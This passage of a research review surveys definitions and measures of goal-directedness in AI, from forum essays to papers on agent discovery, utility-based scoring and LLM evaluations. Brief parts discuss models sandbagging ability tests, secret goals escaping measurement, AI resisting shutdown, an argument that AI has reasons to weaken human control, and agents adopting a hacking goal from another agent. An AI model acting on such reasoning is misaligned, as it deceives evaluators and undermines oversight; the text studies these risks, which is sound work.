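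Carlsmith treated long-term goals as an ingredient of scheming separate from goal-directedness. A system can be fully goal-directed about the current training episode and not care what happens afterwards. Xu treated far-sightedness similarly. Keeping the two separate seems the better choice, since one can then ask how goal-directed a system is, how far ahead its goals reach, and whether training makes either more likely. Carlsmith assumed for his report that advanced AI would be goal-directed, but named confusion about goal-directedness as one of the most likely ways for the whole alignment debate to be badly mistaken.

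### Goal agnosticism

Shah had hoped for capable AI without goals of its own. The forum user porby described one version of this in 2023, in an *FAQ* about "goal agnosticism". A goal-agnostic system has no unconditional preferences about the outside world, and is best described by a utility function that rewards only how it turns inputs into outputs. A random sample of its behaviour should also have a negligible chance of being a dangerously capable optimiser that resists correction.

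The main candidates are models that predict text. Such a model can continue a conversation between two friends, or play the part of a strong chess player without sharing the player's preferences about the board. In porby's comparison, the model's prompt is like a switch with 10⁵⁰⁰ positions, one of which produces a "DevilBot" that tries to bring about the worst possible outcomes. Nobody would find that position by chance, but people don't write prompts at random, and porby acknowledges that the definition doesn't specify how hard it must be to find DevilBot on purpose.

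The vacuity problem makes the part of the definition about utility functions seem weak. A goal-agnostic system is supposed to have a utility function that rewards it for whatever output it would give anyway, but a robot that tries to seize power has one too. So the definition depends on such a function being the *best* description of a language model and a bad description of the robot. Applying the explainability test would have raised the question of how to measure how well a function describes a system, and the definitions by Orseau and colleagues and by Kosoy at least offer ways to start answering it.

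The test about generalization fits porby's case better. An idealised machine that searches every possible course of action for the one least likely to lose at chess might win the same games as a text predictor. Away from the board, the machine would do anything that made losing less likely, while the predictor would go on imitating the kind of text it had learned from. A goal-agnostic system can still do terrible things if somebody sets it up to, but porby claims in *FAQ* that it doesn't tend towards them by itself. Porby gave about a 70% chance that some design of roughly this kind could be both strongly superhuman and useful.

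Shah had faced the same puzzle in 2019 with Garriga-Alonso's theorem-proving program. Neither Shah nor the review settled whether goal-directedness belongs to a program or to the program together with whoever acts on its answers, a question that language models had since made practical. None of the five tests specifies which system to test.

### The forum's own reference page, and a fresh start

The 30 December 2024 version of LessWrong's reference page for goal-directedness, which Shimi helped to edit, lists the review first among the 80 posts on the topic, but the text of the entry doesn't contain the tests or compare definitions. In the entry, a goal "may be defined as" a state of the world that an agent tries to achieve. A goal-directed agent may represent the state it wants, compare this with the present state and plan how to get from one to the other. The entry also describes an implicit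 kind of goal-directedness, in which a system without such a representation follows a policy that makes its surroundings settle into certain states.

These two kinds correspond roughly to the structural and behavioural definitions, so the entry keeps the division the review reported. Limiting goals to states of the world makes the definition narrower, but it also excludes Ngo's "keep my promises". The implicit kind seems to include thermostats. A newcomer wouldn't learn from the entry that people had argued about either point.

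A more recent Alignment Forum series, an advanced introduction to the field, starts afresh. Its opening post, *Goal-Directed Reasoning and Why It Matters*, describes a "thinking loop" in which one part of the mind proposes a plan, another predicts the results, and a third judges them. If the results are judged poor, the loop repeats. The author contrasts this with habit, as when a distracted driver on the way to the doctor's misses the exit and continues on the usual road to work.

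This is the distinction that Dolan and Dayan drew between model-based and habitual control, and Shimi had once used it in the title of a post, *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* The new series draws it from examples and from the design of game-playing programs such as MuZero. The part that judges results needn't be as clever as the part that predicts them. Someone who has never taken heroin can know that it would feel extremely good and still not crave it, because the judging part learns from experience, not from being told.

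The thinking loop is a structural definition, defended on the grounds that a loop generalizes better than habits because it can try out plans in imagination when a problem is really new and habits are no help. The author expects a young AI to care about local results, such as how a user will respond, and a much more capable one to have preferences about the whole future of the universe. The review had made far-sightedness part of the meaning of "goal-directed", but here it is a testable prediction about how goals change as AI improves.

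## Research papers, 2022 to 2026: what they took from the forum reviews

From 2022 onwards, researchers at DeepMind and several universities published papers that define goal-directedness with proofs and experiments. Their reference lists show which papers cite the reviews, but a paper can cite a review without using it, and one of those citing the 2021 review gets it partly wrong.

### Agents as systems that would adapt

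In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy if their actions came to have different effects. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit fits this definition, because it would choose different prices if it knew its customers had become more sensitive to price. The definition excludes a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, since the rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

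The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it heads for only 75% of the time and otherwise slides the other way. Its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it heads right and 0.30 if it heads left. If experimenters instead put the cheese on the left 90% of the time and give the mouse enough trials to learn this, a mouse that wants cheese will start heading left. It will also head left if the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice makes it slide the wrong way 75% of the time.

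Experimenters can run such tests without knowing beforehand which part of a system makes the decisions. They change how one part of the world works, let the system learn about the change, and see which part changes its rule of behaviour. To find out what the mouse wants, they also cut off each variable's further effects. The mouse cares where it lands only because of the cheese, so it stops adapting to the ice once its position no longer affects whether it eats.

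This criterion answers the vacuity problem well. Shah's twitching robot maximises a contrived utility function, but it would go on twitching whatever effect twitching had, so it isn't an agent. The criterion also settles the case of the tic-tac-toe table, which seemed to play perfectly if its goal was assumed to be making three in a row. Suppose the board put every cross in the mirror image of the square the player chose. A minimax player that knew this would change its choices whichever goal it had, but the table wouldn't, so it has neither goal.

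Whether a thermostat is an agent depends on what one counts as part of it. If somebody rewires the heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning in the same way. The training process would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy generally doesn't change, so only the training process counts as an agent.

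That verdict could mislead someone worried about AI risk, because people deploy the finished policy. It also may not hold for newer systems such as language models. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents partly because humans can be told that their actions now have different effects. If a capable language model's instructions explain that a command now deletes files instead of copying them, the model will use another command without being retrained. By the same reasoning, it would often count as an agent in its own right.

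Kenton and colleagues list seven earlier ways to characterise agents, among them Dennett's, Ngo's, Flint's and that of Orseau and colleagues. They then refer readers to the 2021 review and to a survey of agents from 1995 for broader coverage. That one sentence is all they make of the review. They don't use its tests or its verdicts, and they argue with the earlier definitions directly:

- Orseau and colleagues ask whether a goal gives a shorter description of behaviour. If the system makes a single yes-or-no choice, its behaviour is already about as short as a description can be. Their method also considers only what a system actually does, so it might count the rock in the pipe as an agent.
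- Flint doesn't explain which part of an optimizing system is the agent. He suggests looking for the part that one can redirect, but changing almost any part of a system changes where it ends up.
- Ngo has a much stronger kind of agency in mind, and each of his criteria leaves room for interpretation.

The objection to Orseau and colleagues matters most because it applies to any definition based on compression, including Kosoy's. The thermostat had almost no goal-directed intelligence by Kosoy's measure only because its rule was so short. A system with a short rule can still adapt, and adapting is enough to count as goal-directed under the new criterion.

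Kenton and colleagues also apply the criterion to a content recommender. An earlier proposal had such a system maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user, rather than the user's actual clicks, so that it would have no reason to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that this depends on how the model was built. If developers fit it to past users' behaviour, a change in how people respond to recommendations will change the model, and through it the recommender's policy. The recommender then adapts to its own influence on people, which is evidence that it is steering them.

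### How well a goal predicts a policy

Flint's and Ngo's definitions came from forum essays, but the next important paper, *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), drew on no forum post. It set out to measure goal-directedness as a number, whereas *Discovering Agents* gives a yes or no. Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt worked on both papers, and the later one criticises the earlier one's algorithm for depending on which variables the researcher labels as rules of behaviour. Nobody had defined what makes something a rule, so the same mouse counts as an agent in one diagram of the situation and not in another.

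The new measure starts from Dennett's idea that a system has a goal to the extent that ascribing one helps to predict it. In its simplest example, the cheese is on the left or the right with equal probability, and the mouse can see where. Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time. To score it, one proceeds as follows:

1. Pick a candidate goal, here getting the cheese.
2. For each level of success that is possible, find the most random policy that achieves it. These policies are the predictions of somebody who knows the goal and how competent the mouse is, but assumes nothing else.
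3. Choose the one that predicts the mouse best. Here it gives a probability of 0.8 to going towards the cheese and 0.2 to going away.
4. Take the average logarithm of the probabilities it gave to what the mouse did, and subtract the same average for someone who guesses at random.

In symbols, if *m* is the best of these models and the mouse chooses among *n* actions,

score = average of [log *m*(action) − log(1/*n*)]

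For this mouse, the first part is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50, and guessing gives log 0.5 = −0.69, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is predictable and scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. A mouse that succeeds 90% of the time scores about 0.37, and one that chooses at random scores 0. If a mouse makes several decisions, their scores are added together.

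A mouse that always runs *away* from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues defend this score by arguing that such consistent failure is no accident either, and note that one could give these cases a minus sign.

MacDermott and colleagues set three requirements for a measure and prove that theirs meets them. Multiplying a utility function by a constant, or adding one to it, must not change the score. The score must be lowest for random behaviour and highest for a uniquely optimal policy. A system must score zero for any goal that it can't affect. None of these is among the review's five tests, but the first is the property that John Wentworth had found missing from Shimi's formulas in 2021. MacDermott and colleagues meet it by fitting the level of competence separately for each utility function, so that a change of scale cancels out.

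MacDermott and colleagues cite neither the review nor Shah's posts. Their measure is nevertheless a precise form of one of the two proposals the review considered most promising, the version of the intentional stance based on utility maximisation. They developed it from Dennett's book and from inverse reinforcement learning, which already had a method for modelling imperfect agents, and they seem to have done so independently of the review.

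### Windy cliffs and the return of vacuity

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, where it earns 10 points. It loses 10 points if it enters the cliff between the two corners, and 1 point for entering any other square. Wind pushes the agent an extra square towards the cliff 30% of the time.

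In the first experiment, the researchers replaced some of a good policy's moves with random ones. They scored each version twice, once for the environment's actual reward and once for whichever utility function over states a small neural network could find.

| Share of random moves | Score for the actual reward | Score for the best goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
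| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 90% | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall towards zero as the behaviour becomes more random, as they should. But an optimal policy scored 37.8 for the actual reward, so a policy that moves at random one time in ten has already lost most of its score. This is probably because the measure assumes that an agent makes a mistake less often when it would lose more reward, while these policies move at random as often beside the cliff as anywhere else. A system that tries hard but makes mistakes when they matter most will therefore look much less goal-directed than it is.

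In the second experiment, the researchers made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to two, three and four. The optimal policies' scores for the actual reward were 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9 respectively. Success is weaker evidence that a system was trying to succeed when many policies would do well. The scores for the best goal found stayed between 32 and 36, because each policy headed for the nearest goal squares and so looked strongly directed at them. The measure can therefore give a higher score to a narrower goal than to the one the policy was built to pursue.

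The vacuity problem comes back if goals can concern the system's own actions. Every policy without randomness then gets the maximum score, since one can always write a utility function that rewards what it did. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting the researcher measure goals over other variables, such as the agent's position. They concede that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very informative, because the text is its actions. If the researcher leaves out the variable that the system's goal concerns, the score will be misleadingly low.

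Readers of Shah's and Campolo's posts had proposed much the same restriction. It excludes the worst cases, but a human has to decide which variables count.

The measure is also limited to the situations that the system actually meets. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead them to different parts of the world. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that changing the environment, as *Discovering Agents* does, might separate a system's true goals from goals that merely fit its usual surroundings. The limitation is serious for anyone interested in AI risk, because Shah had introduced the concept to predict behaviour in new circumstances.

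### Sparse rewards

Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera published their own measure of goal-directedness later in 2024, after a conference accepted the work by MacDermott and colleagues. The accompanying forum post links to the 2021 review. This link is the clearest connection between the review and this group of papers after *Discovering Agents*.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard describe a method used by Xu and Rivera, who take sparsity of the objective as the mark of goal-directedness. A sparse objective gives a signal in only a few situations, such as when an agent leaves a maze, while a dense one gives a signal almost everywhere. Xu and Rivera train some models on sparse objectives and others on dense ones, then train a classifier to tell the two groups apart by their internal activations.

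Requiring rewards to be sparse resembles Campolo's account of goals as short descriptions, and it restricts the set of possible goals, as the review's first test requires. It excludes the contrived function that rewards a policy at every step. But it allows the version that gives 1 to one complete history and 0 to all others, since that function is maximally sparse. The restriction therefore works only if rewards depend on something simpler than whole histories.

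Later authors disagree on whether the measure is behavioural or structural. Rajcic and Søgaard treat it as the leading example of looking inside a system. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* lists it among the methods that compare a system's actions with those of an optimal policy.

### Willingness and ability

A measure based on success will rank a beginner at chess below a grandmaster even if both are trying equally hard to win. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, set out to correct for this. They define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", and calculate it as

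GD = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result at full ability − random result)

A model scores 1 if it performs as well as its abilities allow, even if it does badly by other standards, and 0 if it does no better than chance.

It is hard to find out what a model could do if it tried. Everitt and colleagues use tasks that divide into simpler ones. In one task, the model must build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure it as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error of about 10%. In a separate test, the model only has to estimate the height of one block. The researchers record its errors, add errors of that size to the true heights of all the blocks, and work out which two the model would pick. They repeat this simulation 10,000 times.

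Suppose, with invented numbers, that two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average, the simulation gives 17 cm, and the model builds 16.5 cm. The model's score is (16.5 − 15) ÷ (17 − 15) = 0.75.

Other tasks asked for two towers of nearly equal height. In some of these, the model also had to carry out the building while 20% of its actions went wrong and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia appeared among the messages. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in March and April 2025. Much stronger models have since replaced them, so the scores are of historical interest, but the pattern is informative:

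- Most models fell short of their abilities, although none of the main tasks involved more than five blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full marks.
- Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro remarked that it should probably measure each block several times, and then went ahead after measuring each one once.
- GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a given tower, but did no better than the others when they also had to plan it. They therefore scored lower.
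- The models came out in roughly the same order on every task, and also when the researchers counted how willingly they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down.
- Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse.

The consistent order is the best evidence that the score measures a property of the model and not of the task. That property might not be motivation, since a model could be able to do each part of a job but be poor at combining them. Everitt and colleagues checked the models' written reasoning and found that the models nearly always had the right plan, which makes poor combining a less likely explanation.

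A less discussed risk is that a model could deliberately do badly on the simple tests, which would make it appear less able than it was, and so more goal-directed. This matters because the systems people most want to examine for hidden goals are the ones with a reason to do badly on purpose.

Everitt and colleagues cite the review twice, both times as an example of work that confuses goal-directedness with performance. This criticism is unfair, because the review's last test requires only minimal ability, and the regret-based version of that test separates what a system could achieve from what it does achieve, much as the formula above does. The criticism fits the proposals the review favoured better than the test, since Kosoy's measure never ranks the less successful of two policies higher for the same goal.

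The review lacked a way to find out how well a system *could* do. Everitt and colleagues supplied one, and their paper would have been stronger if it had presented this as the missing half of an existing idea. The oversight is odder because Rohin Shah, one of the paper's authors, had commented on a draft of the review. The paper's reference list omits both the review and Shah's posts of 2018 and 2019.

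The paper also reverses Shah's original aim of excluding systems that pursue whatever goal their user has, because its score covers only the goal that a user states in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have other aims from its training, such as keeping its answers short, and that these may explain some of the low scores. Because the score doesn't measure goals outside the prompt, a model with a secret goal could receive any score.

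### The new definitions and the old tests

None of these researchers went through the review's five tests, but the tests still bring out how the definitions differ.

| Test | Kenton and colleagues | MacDermott and colleagues | Everitt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted goals | Met: changing what the goal depends on must change the policy | Left to the researcher, who picks the variables | Avoided: the prompt states the goal |
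| Explainability | Not measured | Half met: the goal must predict better than chance | Not addressed |
| Generalization | Met: adapting is the definition | Weak: covers only familiar situations | Partly met: similar order across tasks |
| Far-sightedness | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Competence | No scale, and the proofs assume that agents play optimally | Score rises with success | Met: compares each model with its own ability |

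Explainability is only half met in the middle column because MacDermott and colleagues compare the goal with random guessing, not with the *mechanistic* explanation the review called for. If the thermostat always chooses correctly between heating and not heating, the goal of a warm room predicts its choices perfectly and it scores the maximum of 0.69 per decision, even though a description of its switch would predict them just as well. The other paper, which shares two authors with this one, puts the same thermostat at the bottom of the scale because it never adapts.

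All three leave out far-sightedness, which alignment researchers once seemed to agree was fundamental. MacDermott and colleagues do prove a relevant theorem. If a system can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, its score for goals about tomorrow is at least as high as its score for goals about next week. They present this as good news because an observer need not look far ahead to find evidence of a goal. But an observer also can't tell from a high score for tomorrow whether the system's goal ends there. The argument that an AI will resist being switched off depends on how far ahead its goal extends, so anyone using the measure to assess this risk would need to test that separately.

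### Whether anybody can measure it objectively

Rajcic and Søgaard think this whole line of research rests on a mistake. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, they return to the mouse example and ask what wanting the cheese would mean. The mouse might want this piece or any piece, now or later, to eat it or only to keep it from others. It might want cheese only if there are olives too. These are all different goals, but the same run across the grid fits every one of them. If researchers choose one, the score reflects their choice.

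Rajcic and Søgaard also offer some awkward cases for the behavioural definition. In one, the grid contains no cheese, so wandering at random is as good a way to get cheese as any other. They conclude that the definition is too permissive, because it would make every agent goal-directed towards things it cannot reach. But MacDermott and colleagues had proved that their measure gives a score of zero in such cases. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is then also the highest score available. This is true, but it isn't a problem for the measure, because a score of zero means that there is no evidence of a goal.

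Goal-directedness is harder to measure when two mice can see each other's actions and may be competing for the cheese. If one moves away from the cheese, the other has to decide whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, which depends on what the first mouse expects the second to think. Methods for such situations exist, but the calculations grow exponentially. A measure designed for one agent in a passive world may therefore fail when AI systems interact with people and each other.

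Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside a system doesn't solve the problem of identifying its goal, because different mechanisms can pursue the same goal and because a goal may lie partly outside the system. A mouse might find cheese by searching for something yellow, without representing cheese. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained classifiers to identify the task from a network's weights. The classifiers did no better than chance.

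That experiment supports a narrow conclusion. Sorting points into two groups is hardly the kind of goal that worries safety researchers, and failing to read it from raw weights doesn't rule out reading a plan from a working agent's activity.

Rajcic and Søgaard mainly claim that a goal-directedness score describes the fit between a system and somebody's model of it. MacDermott and colleagues could accept most of this, since their definition always refers to a particular set of candidate goals. Once the researchers have fixed the goals, the variables and the environment, anyone who repeats the calculation should get the same number. Dennett had argued similarly that the usefulness of a stance depends on the observer but is a matter of fact for any given observer. Rajcic and Søgaard do establish that, without those details, a single number for a system's goal-directedness has no clear meaning.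 They recommend watching how agents behave in realistic simulations instead, and allow that the existing measures may still be useful in suitable settings.

The paper cites neither the review nor Shah's posts. This is a pity, because its mouse-and-cheese problem is the same as the problem of the restricted set of goals, and those sources describe five years of attempts to solve it.

### An agent with a blurred map

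The review's test of competence left out beliefs, so it would count a driver who follows a wrong map as inefficient. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tries to account for the agent's beliefs.

The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, move through grids with walls to a goal square. It chose an optimal move 97% of the time in 7 by 7 grids and 79% in 15 by 15 grids. Rotating a grid or swapping its start and goal made no significant difference, so the errors did not come from a bias toward certain layouts.

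The researchers then trained a small network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activations. The reconstructions were blurred, but they usually put the goal within two squares of its true position. The researchers worked out which moves would have been best if the reconstruction had been accurate. On average, 58% of the model's wrong moves were among them.

Taken at face value, the results attribute more than half of the model's failures to errors about the world rather than a lack of goal-directedness. That share is probably too high. The model has only four possible moves, and often more than one is good, so an imprecise map will make some mistakes look reasonable by chance. The researchers also found that altering the activations at a single layer didn't reliably change what the model did, so they haven't shown that the model uses the map they recovered to choose its moves.

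Another result supports Rajcic and Søgaard. When the grid contained a key but no door, the key was useless, yet the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. The researchers suspect that it had learned from games that keys lead to progress. Its behaviour fits the goal of reaching the square and collecting keys on the way slightly better than the goal of just reaching the square, although nobody had told it to collect keys.

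### Groups as agents, and what papers cite now

The review mentioned that a group can be more goal-directed than its members. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond develop this idea in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) without citing the review. They treat a group as an agent if modelling it as one successfully predicts its behaviour.

Jørgensen and colleagues take up a puzzle from *Discovering Agents* about a common design in reinforcement learning. An "actor" chooses actions, and a "critic" predicts how well each will turn out. The actor's only goal is to follow the critic's advice, and the critic's only goal is to predict accurately. The pair plainly pursues the reward, even though neither part does so on its own. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that one can replace the two with a single agent that maximises reward, and that this simpler model gives correct predictions.

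In a simulation, 1,000 citizens in five countries voted on pollution levels. The aim was to test whether treating each country as an agent would predict the results. When the median vote decided, this approach reduced the prediction error by 89% compared with assuming that nothing changes. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for everyone, it made the predictions 9% worse. So the voting rule determines how much a country behaves like an agent.

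The vacuity problem recurs in the paper by Jørgensen and colleagues, who note that anything is a perfect agent if its utility function is constant, since every action is then equally good. They therefore require a "non-trivial" agent to behave differently in at least two settings. This excludes rocks but still admits a worn thermostat that switches at a different temperature in a damp climate, because it behaves differently in two settings even though a constant utility function fits it. Kenton and colleagues avoid this by requiring the system to respond to what its actions *lead to*.

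Reference lists show how the discussion has moved:

| Paper | Cites the 2021 review? | Cites other forum posts? | Cites *Measuring Goal-Directedness*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues, 2022 | Yes, as further reading | Yes, including Flint's | Too early |
| MacDermott and colleagues, 2024 | No | No | n/a |
| Everitt and colleagues, 2025 | Yes, to disagree | Yes | Yes |
| Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025 | No | No | Yes, as the main target |
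| *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation*, 2026 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Jørgensen and colleagues, 2026 | No | No | Yes |

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* has become the standard source for a formal definition. All four later papers in the table cite it, along with Xu and Rivera. In *The Veto Variable* (2026), Clark argues that even a well-meaning AI has reasons to weaken human control over it. Clark defines goal-directedness by a formal measure that matches the description of the one in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, and answers the complaint that goals are a matter of interpretation by saying that the measure at least makes the interpretation explicit.

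The researchers who tested GPT-OSS-20B cite a 2025 LessWrong post on instrumental goals, and Everitt and colleagues cite a LessWrong report on the goal-directedness of language models, so academic snobbery about forum posts can't fully explain the review's absence. A more likely reason is that the review offers no formula that can be applied to a system, while the papers since 2024 are mostly about measurement. Dennett is the source that all six papers share.

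New lists of criteria continue to appear. *Defining AI Agents* (September 2026), a compendium, divides goal-directed behaviour into intentionality, goal complexity, goal execution, resilience and adaptation. For intentionality it uses Chiappetta and Mahari's definition, which draws on American case law and philosophical writing on intent and requires purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence. Foresight and commitment over time come close to the far-sightedness that the formal measures had dropped, and coherence was one of Ngo's six criteria. The list is meant for regulation, and higher levels of intentionality call for stricter risk management.

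*Math for AI safety* (2026), which invites mathematicians to work on the field's problems, treats the definition of goal-directedness as an open question. It recommends Dennett's stance as an increasingly useful way to predict AI agents, citing a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of agents took up the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face, which came from another AI agent rather than a person. It offers two starting points for a mathematical definition, the familiar utility maximiser and an agent that acts to make its own predictions come true. Until there is a definition, it suggests measuring a system's time horizon, which doesn't require deciding what a goal is. The time horizon is the difficulty of the hardest tasks that the system completes about half the time.
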